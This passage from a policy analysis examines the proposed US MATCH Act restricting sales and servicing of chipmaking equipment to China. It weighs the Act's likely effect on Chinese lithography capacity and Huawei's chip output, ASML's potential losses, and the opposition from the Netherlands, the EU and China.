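Senate Democrats nevertheless used Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month to press Republicans for votes on the export control bills, which Schumer, Warren and Kim did at a news conference on September 23. Schumer called Trump "the very first president who has negotiated away our export controls" and said Trump "could take action today". Warren said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, should be kept away from the talks with Xi.

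Schumer had a point about the president's powers, since BIS could tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment without Congress. But his complaint about Republicans was weaker, because they had already agreed to put the bills in the manager's amendment, and the Democrats' vote in July had helped delay the defense bill.

The full Senate had not passed its defense bill by mid-October, so *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version on October 15. The table shows the MATCH Act's status at that point.

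| Text | Stage in mid-October 2026 | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| House defense bill | The House passed it in July | Probably absent |
| Senate committee's defense bill | Awaiting debate in the full Senate | Probably absent |
| Senate manager's amendment | Awaiting adoption by the Senate | Reportedly present, in a stronger form than the House committee's |

The conservative groups wrote their letter to avoid a repeat of 2025. American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation asked House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to keep all three chip bills in the final text of the defense bill. They warned that current controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment "may prove entirely inadequate" without stronger legislation. The foundation had also published one of the more detailed analyses in favor of the MATCH Act.

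## Whether the controls would slow Chinese chipmaking

The MATCH Act would probably slow China's production of advanced chips, and ending servicing would slow it more at first than banning sales of new machines. Chinese fabs already own enough DUV immersion machines to expand for some time without buying more, but they would have much more trouble replacing the machines if the machines wore out.

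### The machines China already has

Public figures for the number of DUV immersion machines in China are estimates. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the number at more than 300. It also reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

A rough check supports the figure of 300. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 machines imported from 2021 to 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) multiplies the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024 by China's 70 percent share to estimate that about 90 arrived that year, at a cost of $5 billion to $7 billion. At those prices, $13 billion would buy roughly 170 to 230 machines, or 80 to 140 after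 subtracting the 90 from 2024. Adding these to the earlier 180 gives 260 to 320, not counting machines bought before 2021. The total could be lower if some of the money was spent on cheaper dry machines.

TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) gives a much larger figure, but that figure isn't comparable because it counts measuring instruments as well as lithography machines.

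China bought only 15 to 20 immersion machines a year in 2021 and 2022, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. The jump to 90 looks like stockpiling, though a backlog of earlier orders may explain part of it. China has kept buying, and Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that ASML expected about €9 billion of revenue from China in 2026, or 20 percent of its total.

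### What a ban on new sales would stop

The American Enterprise Institute also estimated that the machines from 2024 could produce "several million" wafers a year. Most are NXT:1980 models, which print at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million passes a year if they never stop. Ninety of them could make about 216 million passes. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV machines must use two to four passes for about a dozen of them, so each wafer takes roughly 90 to 120 passes. That comes to about 2 million wafers a year. To reach the institute's figure, the fabs would have to print some of the simpler layers on other machines.

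No fab runs its machines nonstop, but Huawei needs only a small fraction of that total. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million AI dies. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one AI chip may contain more than one. If a wafer holds 60 such dies and only a fifth of them work (the institute's low figure for SMIC's 5 nm process), Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers a year. Fewer than 15 machines could print them, even at half speed.

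Outsiders can't check directly whether a shortage of lithography machines limits Huawei's output, because SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm capacity. But the arithmetic suggests that it doesn't. Poor yields, other equipment and a lack of memory are more likely constraints. A sales ban would therefore do little in its first year or two to limit the number of Chinese AI chips.

The AI Futures Project takes a stricter view, writing that China can't expand 7 nm production without either imports or better machines of its own. That would become true once fabs had moved all their suitable machines to advanced work. Moving them would also reduce the output of memory chips and ordinary chips, which the same machines print.

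The ban would have a clearer effect on new fabs. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited a Reuters story that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7 nm production line in Shanghai. Huali's fab was not on the Entity List, and no ally had restricted sales to it. The committee warned that the fab might have all the machines it needed before governments agreed to restrict it. McGuire makes a similar complaint about new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, which SMIC describes as 28 nm sites. He says there is evidence of more advanced work there, but does not present it. Under a countrywide ban on DUV immersion machines, officials would no longer have to establish what a fab was making before blocking sales of those machines to it.

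### How a machine runs down without servicing

A DUV immersion machine needs regular maintenance because its laser uses up gas, its optics degrade under ultraviolet light, and its moving parts drift out of alignment. The American Enterprise Institute says specialized maintenance visits happen about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do the work.

Poor maintenance would affect advanced chips first, because their repeated patterning leaves less room for alignment errors than the fewer passes needed for a 28 nm chip. A machine could therefore become useless for making AI chips long before it stopped working.

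Predictions of how fast this would happen vary widely. ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts think advanced tools would be inoperable within a year. FDD Action, which supports the bill, says it could make Huawei's fleet obsolete within a few years. McGuire expects existing production to "degrade" but gives no date. He also doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML. None of these sources cites data on how often the machines fail.

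The closest precedent suggests a slower decline. After the October 2022 controls, all the American toolmakers stopped on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs, according to McGuire. Three years later, SMIC's most advanced fab was still operating and expanding. McGuire attributes this partly to continued help from companies in allied countries, which the MATCH Act would end. The American companies also make different kinds of machines, which are easier to replace than ASML's. Even so, the precedent makes a general breakdown within a year seem unlikely.

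ASML already faces some American restrictions on its work in China. Its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said the company can service most machines there but can't use American spare parts, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Engineers and spare parts

Most of the people who maintain these machines would stay in China. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire local engineers for their Chinese offices, and the industry often uses subcontractors. A Chinese fab could hire the same people at higher salaries. It would be harder to replace the engineers ASML flies in from the Netherlands and elsewhere for some specialized jobs. Local engineers might also lose access to ASML's software and technical support, so their experience would become less useful as the machines changed or developed unfamiliar faults.

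Parts are probably the bigger difficulty. China would need lasers, optics, sensors and many smaller components that meet ASML's specifications. Unauthorized suppliers already sell parts based on leaked designs, and Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements for some light sources. Fabs could also take parts from less useful machines to keep the best ones running, which is easier with a fleet of 300. They would have at least the 150 days before the controls took effect to stockpile parts.

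The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 *Financial Times* report that Chinese fabs had improved older ASML machines without ASML's help, using secondhand components and outside engineers, well enough to sustain 7 nm production. This weakens the claim that ASML's withdrawal would halt Chinese chipmaking. It also helps explain why the committee wants to restrict components as well as complete machines.

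Enforcement would be difficult inside China. US officials need Chinese permission to check where a machine is, arranging a visit can take months, and Chinese security staff escort the officials. The United States could monitor ASML's employees and shipments much more easily than it could monitor a former employee who now works for SMIC. An effective servicing ban would remove official support and make repairs slower, costlier and less reliable, but an unofficial repair trade would remain.

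The later House texts make even that uncertain, since they require a license for servicing but don't clearly tell officials to refuse it.

### Why lithography is harder to replace

The House committee rates Chinese etching and deposition machines lower than ChinaTalk does, and writes that Chinese suppliers still lag in most categories needed for the most advanced chips. McGuire, who is more pessimistic still, estimated in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, which first went on sale in 2004. These views are easier to reconcile than they look, because a fab can use a good Chinese etching machine alongside foreign equipment, but a fab with only Chinese equipment needs a Chinese machine that works for every step, including lithography.

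CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography China's "most stubborn bottleneck". A lithography machine must combine a light source, lenses and fast-moving stages with almost no error. ASML improved its machines over two decades by working with the world's best chipmakers, but Chinese toolmakers have had little such help. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese semiconductor executive who said in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

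That had begun to change by July 2026. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, and Sterling reported plans for five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. On July 30, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five. In fab validation, a chipmaker tests a machine in its own factory before relying on it for production.

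The 25 machines would be about 8 percent of a fleet of 300. By comparison, ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. If its machines proved reliable, Aishengna could replace some of the fleet's broken machines by the end of 2027, but not the whole fleet.

SMEE, China's older lithography company, showed new machines in November and said that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing systems were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The percentage doesn't show how precise or fast the machines are, and the remaining components could include the hardest ones to make.

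Before the July news, the AI Futures Project had forecast that Chinese immersion machines would reach large-scale 7 nm production in the mid-2030s. It made two estimates from ASML's history. The first added the 27 to 30 years between early DUV machines and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018 to possible starting dates for the Chinese effort, which gave 2032 to 2038. The second matched a 28 nm machine that SMIC was testing in 2025 with ASML's technology of 2007. From 2007, ASML took eight years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 years to make 7 nm chips in volume with DUV machines. Adding those periods to 2025 gave 2033 to 2036.

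Aishengna's machine changes the second calculation only slightly. If the machine matches ASML's NXT:1950i, which shipped in 2009, the same steps would take six to nine years and end between 2032 and 2035.

Both methods are based on a single company's history. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which designs worked, has hired former ASML employees and can spend without expecting a quick profit. The forecasters also say AI might speed up the work. But China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's had, and a delay in one component can delay the whole machine.

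China is further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project had built a prototype partly from secondhand ASML parts, and that it could produce EUV light but not yet working chips. The AI Futures Project forecasts large-scale production of 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines between 2037 and 2044. According to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026), US officials suspected in June that one of ASML's machines had reached China. ASML said this was impossible.

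### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four for the same year, largely because they don't count the same thing.

| What is estimated | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Production in 2025 | At most 200,000 AI chips | US officials, cited by the House committee |
| Shipments in 2025 | 800,000 AI chips | A press report from April 2025, cited by the American Enterprise Institute |
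| Target for 2026 | 1.6 million dies | A press report from September 2025, cited by the American Enterprise Institute |
| Production in 2026 | 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips | Reports cited by the Foundation for American Innovation |

The lower figure for 2025 covers what Huawei could produce that year, while the higher one includes chips containing dies that TSMC had made earlier. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese company that passed them to Huawei. The higher figure also dates from April, before most of the year's shipments, so it mostly reflected planned shipments.

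The two figures for 2026 roughly agree if each chip contains two dies. These figures matter more for the MATCH Act because Huawei is running out of TSMC's dies and will depend increasingly on SMIC.

Huawei's chips are also weaker than American ones. McGuire put the best Chinese AI chip at 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one in late 2025. He projected from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that Huawei's best chip would fall to 4 percent of Nvidia's by the end of 2027. That makes 750,000 Huawei chips equal to 150,000 of the best American chips at the first ratio and 30,000 at the second. The Foundation for American Innovation says that Huawei's 2026 production is less than 1 percent of US-designed output after adjusting for quality. The American Enterprise Institute similarly puts Chinese capacity at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the United States and its partners.

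China's share of the computing power already in use is larger, because it can include imported chips. The foundation says the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent, but it also says Chinese companies control only about 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips sold in recent years. The 15 percent probably covers computers located in China, including older ones, while the 5 percent covers newer chips owned by Chinese companies.

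A shortage of memory may limit Huawei before a shortage of lithography machines does. The House committee wrote in April that CXMT had not reached mass production of high-bandwidth memory, leaving China with "virtually no domestic supply". The Foundation for American Innovation instead points to CXMT's rapid growth in this kind of memory. Both could be right, since supply can grow quickly from almost nothing and still fall short of demand. The MATCH Act could hold back China's AI chips by restricting CXMT, even if SMIC had all the lithography machines it wanted.

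The act would not affect the other ways to get computing power that the committee describes. Chinese companies can buy some American chips legally, smuggle others or rent them abroad. The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could reach China, twice the US estimate of Huawei's production for 2025. Sales were small through mid-2026, however. The committee also cites a report that ByteDance was using about 36,000 newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It therefore recommends the MATCH Act alongside separate bills on chip sales, smuggling and cloud access.

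### What earlier controls achieved

The 2019 ban on EUV sales is the best evidence that countrywide controls can slow Chinese chipmaking. Seven years later, China had no commercial EUV machine and could not make 5 nm chips at scale. SMIC had developed a 5 nm process with DUV machines, but the American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that it costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and that as few as 20 percent of the chips work.

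SMIC would probably have advanced faster if it had been able to buy EUV machines. It was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, four years after TSMC began producing them. TSMC used EUV machines to move from 7 nm to 5 nm in two years. At the same pace, SMIC would have reached 5 nm in about 2024. It might have taken longer because it had fewer customers and less experience, but it would not have had to depend on repeated DUV exposures.

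The narrower controls of 2022 to 2024 have a more mixed record. McGuire says Chinese logic chips went from two generations behind the leaders in 2019 to three in 2025, or five if measured by the most advanced chips China can produce without tight limits. He helped develop US technology controls in government, so he is not a neutral judge. His comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the controls from that of TSMC's own progress. During the same period, China bought record amounts of equipment and expanded its 7 nm production, which suggests these controls limited the quality of its chips more than the quantity.

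### Whether controls speed up Chinese toolmakers

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML would lose sales under the act, but independent researchers make the same argument. Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center told Reuters that US controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls made China's push for self-reliance more urgent and unified.

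The timing supports the argument that export controls encourage China to build its own chipmaking tools. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that grew out of Huawei, was founded in 2021, the year after Huawei lost access to TSMC. Aishengna followed in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, according to *China's DUV shock* (Li 2026). Chinese fabs also became more willing to test local machines, probably because they feared losing their foreign suppliers.

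China wanted to build its own chipmaking equipment before the controls existed, though. SMEE was founded in 2002 as part of a state program, and the government made EUV machines a goal in its 2015 industrial plan. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push ASML out. Without controls, Chinese toolmakers would probably have had the same political support but fewer customers, while Chinese chipmakers would have had much better machines.

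The MATCH Act might put less new pressure on Chinese companies to replace foreign technology than the earlier controls did. Van der Lugt says Chinese companies "already do not really trust" Dutch technology in the long run, and if so, they have reason to develop alternatives whether or not Congress acts. The act would also make those alternatives harder to develop by restricting parts for Chinese toolmakers. McGuire says these toolmakers have kept buying components from Japan and other allied countries, which has weakened the American restrictions. If the allies stopped those sales, customers would be more eager to buy from Aishengna and SMEE, but the two companies would have fewer foreign parts to build with.

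## How the Netherlands, Japan, the European Union and China responded

The Netherlands led the allied opposition to the MATCH Act. Its ministers began with polite written objections in May 2026, and by early December they had the European Union's support and planned to appeal directly to President Trump. Japan said very little in public. China also opposed the bill, and in April it adopted regulations that could let it punish foreign companies for obeying American law.

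### The Dutch objections

Michiel Hoogeveen, a member of the Dutch parliament for the right-wing party JA21, sent the government written questions about the bill on April 10. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma answered on May 12, and parliament published the exchange as Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026). Sjoerdsma wrote that the cabinet viewed the bill with concern and that members of Congress had to form their own opinion of it. But he firmly opposed its extraterritorial reach, meaning its application of American law to exports from other countries. Dutch officials had already objected to this in Washington, and the prime minister and two other ministers had repeated the objection during the Dutch king and queen's visit to the United States.

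The answers also describe a conflict between two ways of controlling exports. The Netherlands follows the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Sjoerdsma wrote that under this regulation, Dutch policy singles out no country, officials judge each application on its merits, and export control is not an export ban. The MATCH Act would have officials refuse by default whenever the buyer was a Chinese-owned fab. If the Netherlands instead refused applications one by one, it would have to give reasons for each refusal, and ASML could probably contest them in a Dutch court.

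In his June 15 answers to a second set of questions, Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote that European law offers several ways to soften the effects of other countries' extraterritorial laws, but he wouldn't speculate about using them. The best known are the EU's blocking statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, and its Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which lets the EU answer economic pressure with trade restrictions. Using the blocking statute would be awkward for ASML, which would then break European law by obeying the United States. Both times, members of parliament asked whether a servicing ban would force ASML to break its contracts, and Sjoerdsma didn't answer directly.

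Later in June, Sjoerdsma met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington, van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. This was the second trip Dutch ministers had made there about the bill in a short period. He seemed mainly irritated afterward, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

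The Dutch government became blunter after Schumer called on November 10 for the bill to be passed. In mid-November a foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On November 25 Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that he opposed unilateral measures with extraterritorial effects, and that the Netherlands had to make its own decisions on export controls. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, presents his remarks as part of an allied revolt against Washington. But they were consistent with what Dutch ministers had said since May, and Berendsen promised China nothing about ASML's future sales. His position also left the Netherlands free to restrict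 exports itself.

Sjoerdsma told parliament the next day that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. He also warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. None of the published texts would clearly end all of ASML's business there. They exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China and don't name the older dry lithography machines.

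That day, almost every party present backed a motion by Hoogeveen that called on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). The motion said the Netherlands shared American security concerns about sensitive chip technology, so its supporters could still accept a narrower law. Parliament's foreign trade committee then wrote to Congress that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) calls such direct contact between parliaments unusual. On December 4 Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send a letter, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

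Jetten also planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) outlines his argument that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe, so the United States would also suffer if ASML lost market share. His government was preparing for him to fail, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten to raise MATCH Act and US chip restrictions* (2026). Sjoerdsma said the Netherlands would formally ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it became law. That request could have some effect, because BIS and the State Department would decide whether allied controls were good enough.

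### What ASML could lose

Estimates of ASML's possible losses range from about $1 billion to about €9 billion a year, mostly because they measure different things. The table includes figures from IO+'s November article, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and its October article.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 33 percent of €32.7 billion | China's share of ASML's revenue in 2025 | IO+, November |
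| 27 percent | China's share of ASML's revenue in 2025 | CSIS |
| About 20 percent | ASML's forecast of China's share in 2026 | Quell |
| €3.29 billion of €11.66 billion | Worldwide revenue from machines already sold, third quarter of 2026 | Faisal |
| $1 billion to $1.5 billion | The usual estimate of service revenue at risk | IO+, October |
| Up to $9 billion | All Chinese sales at risk | IO+, October |
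| 14 to 15 percent of revenue | Loss from a full servicing ban, as estimated by ASML's finance chief | IO+, November |

The difference between the two shares for 2025 amounts to about €2 billion. ASML reports machine sales by region every quarter, so the higher share may cover only machines and the lower one all revenue, including servicing.

The largest estimate is probably in the wrong currency. At its third-quarter rate, ASML would sell about €47 billion a year, and 20 percent of that is a little over €9 billion, about what ASML expected from China in 2026. That figure is an upper limit on the sales the bill could affect, because it presumably includes sales to the Samsung and SK Hynix fabs that the bill exempts.

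ASML's revenue from servicing machines in China is harder to estimate. The division that looks after machines already sold brought in 28 percent of ASML's revenue in the third quarter, but that figure covers all countries. ChinaTalk writes that servicing machines in China can supply as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income, but doesn't name the company. That figure can't apply to ASML in 2026, because all of its Chinese business, including new machines, makes up only about 20 percent of its revenue.

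Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimated that a servicing ban would reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, much more than the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion. His figure may include lost sales of new machines, because a Chinese fab would have little reason to buy a machine that ASML couldn't install or repair. He expected operating income to fall by 16 to 17 percent, slightly more than revenue, which suggests that the lost business is more profitable than average.

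ASML could absorb losses of this size, though they would be serious. Its net profit rose to €5 billion in the third quarter, from €2.1 billion a year earlier, because of demand for AI chips. Some of its Chinese sales might disappear even without the act, since the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. The Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes, however, called the act "disastrous for ASML", and these figures don't include the longer-term risk that Chinese competitors would take ASML's place, first in China and then elsewhere.

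### Japan and Tokyo Electron

Little is public about where the Japanese government and Tokyo Electron stand, or how much the company earns from servicing machines in China. Tokyo Electron has at least as much reason to worry as ASML, because it has relied more heavily on Chinese customers. It would probably lose more under the Senate bill than under Baumgartner's later House texts, which no longer name the cryogenic etching machines it makes. Nikon, Canon, Screen Holdings and Advantest also sell equipment to Chinese fabs, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment*.

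Japan's silence doesn't mean it agrees with the bill. Benson and Linafelter write in their CSIS analysis that Japan has tried to minimize Chinese retaliation, and a public argument about the MATCH Act would draw attention to the limits it has already discreetly placed on its toolmakers. They also cite Trump's comments about Japan as a reason Japanese politicians would find closer cooperation difficult.

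If Japan adopted matching controls and the Netherlands didn't, Washington would restrict only Dutch exports, and the Dutch government would lose its most important potential partner in resisting the law.

### The European Union's support

EU trade ministers discussed the bill in Brussels on November 30. Afterward Trade Commissioner Maros Sefcovic said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed", a phrase that also appears in The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relies on POLITICO's reporting, says that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, and that several ministers raised the matter with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. The EU said it shared the American security aim, according to dpa-AFX's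 *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

Sefcovic also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", which might be true of illegal shipments. The bill's sponsors complain mainly about sales that European rules allow, such as ASML's sales to Chinese companies that are under US restrictions, and better enforcement of those rules wouldn't stop them.

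Germany has its own reason to object, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply essential parts for ASML's machines. Zeiss warned that the measures would disproportionately burden European technology companies and could disrupt global supply chains.

The disruption could also reach companies that sell nothing to Chinese fabs. CSIS points out that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's machines, and that memory prices had already risen by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. If the two companies produced less, European data centers and electronics makers would probably pay more for memory. The increase would depend on how quickly the machines deteriorated and how much more memory Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could produce.

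EU member states still run their own export controls, so the European Commission can't adopt matching restrictions for the Netherlands or grant ASML an export license. But it can negotiate with Washington on behalf of a much larger market and threaten trade measures that the Dutch government couldn't impose alone.

### The argument over sovereignty

The Netherlands holds that each country is responsible for its own export laws. On this view, the Dutch government decides what Dutch factories may export, even if the United States thinks Dutch controls are too weak.

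Supporters of the bill reply that the United States has already tried persuasion. ChinaTalk says talks with the Netherlands and Japan go back at least to the Biden administration, and asks opponents where they would draw the line after years of talks to "little avail". This understates what the talks achieved, since they led to the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023. But the criticism is stronger on servicing than on sales, because ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs.

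The other reply is that allies already tolerate some American jurisdiction over these machines. According to ChinaTalk, the Dutch and Japanese governments have implicitly allowed the United States to use the foreign direct product rule against smuggling in other countries. That concession is limited because it helps enforce bans the allies have adopted themselves, whereas the MATCH Act would block sales that Dutch law permits.

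The dispute over ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i is a closer precedent. The Netherlands tolerated American control over some sales of these machines for almost a year before it took over the licensing. This suggests that the Dutch government will accept American jurisdiction for a while but will tighten its own rules to end it.

Some European politicians also accuse the United States of inconsistency. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, both members of the European Parliament, argue that selective American enforcement could erode European trust, according to IO+. Critics point out that Nvidia can still sell some advanced AI chips to China while the bill would restrict ASML's machines. This is a fair complaint about American policy as a whole, but less fair to sponsors such as Schumer, who want to restrict the chips as well.

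Analysts disagree about how much damage the bill would do to the alliances. ChinaTalk considers it minor next to Trump's threats to annex Greenland and withdraw from NATO, which didn't cause a complete break, but CSIS argues that such threats have made allied politicians less willing to accept legally binding changes. The two views are compatible, because the Netherlands could remain a loyal member of NATO and still give BIS less help with tracing machines and parts. The United States would need that help to enforce the act.

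### The Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States claimed similar authority over European companies in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop construction of a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. He had imposed sanctions after Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981. In June 1982 he extended them to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under license.

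European governments were also worried about Poland, but the extension outraged them. According to ChinaTalk, they ordered their companies to resume work. In September, a court in The Hague told Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment for the pipeline despite the American ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

The MATCH Act makes much the same legal claim, that American technology gives the United States authority over goods a foreign company makes abroad. The Dutch government again shares the security concern but rejects the method. ASML could receive conflicting orders from two governments, as Sensor Nederland did.

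ChinaTalk finds the comparison with Reagan's pipeline sanctions weak because Reagan acted with little consultation, while the MATCH Act follows years of talks and would give allies at least 150 days to act first. It also argues that European leaders saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the bill threatens the income of particular companies. The first difference is real, but Dutch ministers would dispute the second. Sjoerdsma called the bill a matter of national interest, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), and Jetten regards lithography as a source of European influence over Washington and Beijing.

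The Dutch response of 1982 would also be harder to repeat because ASML relies on lasers from Cymer, its American subsidiary. The Dutch government could order ASML to keep servicing SMIC's machines, but it couldn't order Cymer to send lasers from California. If the United States withheld them, ASML would have trouble building machines for all its customers. That gives Washington a powerful threat, though carrying it out would hurt American chipmakers too.

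Reagan could also end the dispute by lifting his own sanctions. Trump couldn't repeal an act of Congress, so the planned Dutch request for non-enforcement would depend on his officials' discretion in applying the law. The pipeline dispute is therefore better evidence that allies would resist the act than that they would defeat it.

### China's objections and the April regulations

China's Commerce Ministry objected within days of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on April 22. It said the legislation would "severely disrupt" the international trade order and undermine the global chip supply chain, according to The Next Web. The ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies but announced no specific retaliation.

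People's Daily also quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accusing the United States of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He was talking about a US rule of November 16 on remote access to advanced chips, but China's objection to the MATCH Act is much the same.

China had created a legal basis for retaliation before the committee vote. On April 7, its State Council, or cabinet, issued two sets of regulations that are easy to confuse.

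The regulations on extraterritorial jurisdiction let China take countermeasures when a foreign country's measures violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. Chinese officials would presumably decide whether a foreign measure meets these conditions. In his June answers to the Dutch parliament, Sjoerdsma said the countermeasures could apply outside China. He added that China had announced a list of foreign organizations and individuals that help carry out other countries' extraterritorial laws.

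China's supply chain security regulations, known as Order No. 834, authorize legal action against companies that officials consider harmful to the country's supply chains. More than 15 agencies monitor those chains, according to The Next Web. CSIS describes the order as a single framework for tools China already had, including export controls and measures against foreign sanctions.

These rules could expose ASML to penalties whether or not it complies with American restrictions. If the company had a contract to maintain machines at an SMIC fab and the United States banned the work, ASML would risk American fines or the loss of American parts by continuing. But if it stopped, China could put it on the new list or penalize it for breaking the contract. IO+ reports that under this year's Chinese decrees, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign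 sanctions.

A Dutch ban might reduce part of this risk. If ASML refused to ship a machine from the Netherlands, it would be obeying its own government, so China would find it harder to blame the refusal on an American extraterritorial law. But Order No. 834 could still apply, and China would have more reason to retaliate against the Netherlands.

### How China might retaliate

Restricting mineral exports is probably China's quickest way to retaliate. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony in December 2024, and restricted seven rare earth metals in April 2025. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year but kept the license requirements, and it partly suspended the rare earth restrictions. Chinese officials could slow the licenses without announcing a new policy. According to CSIS, the Netherlands relies on critical Chinese imports for its advanced manufacturing.

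In 2025 the Dutch government took back control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure linked to the affiliates rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories as far away as Mexico. But intervening in a Chinese-owned business is a more direct provocation than refusing to export a machine. China protested the 2023 Dutch controls on DUV machines, as IO+ notes, but ASML went on to sell China record numbers of the machines that were still allowed.

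China also has reasons to spare ASML. Chinese fabs would still want whatever parts, older machines and technical help the law allowed, and severe penalties could drive ASML out of China completely. CSIS expects retaliation to affect European makers of consumer goods too, and they would be safer targets. The Dutch government has refused to speculate about retaliation.

ChinaTalk suggests that China might react less strongly to an act of Congress than to a decision by Trump, because he could say he had no choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has thanked Congress for giving him that excuse in talks with China over another bill. The newsletter cites the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union, as a precedent that provoked little reaction, but the Soviet Union responded in January 1975 by refusing to put its 1972 trade agreement with the United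 States into effect. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that China might restrict rare earths regardless of who was responsible for the law.

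## The Nvidia scandal and the three-bill package in November and December 2026

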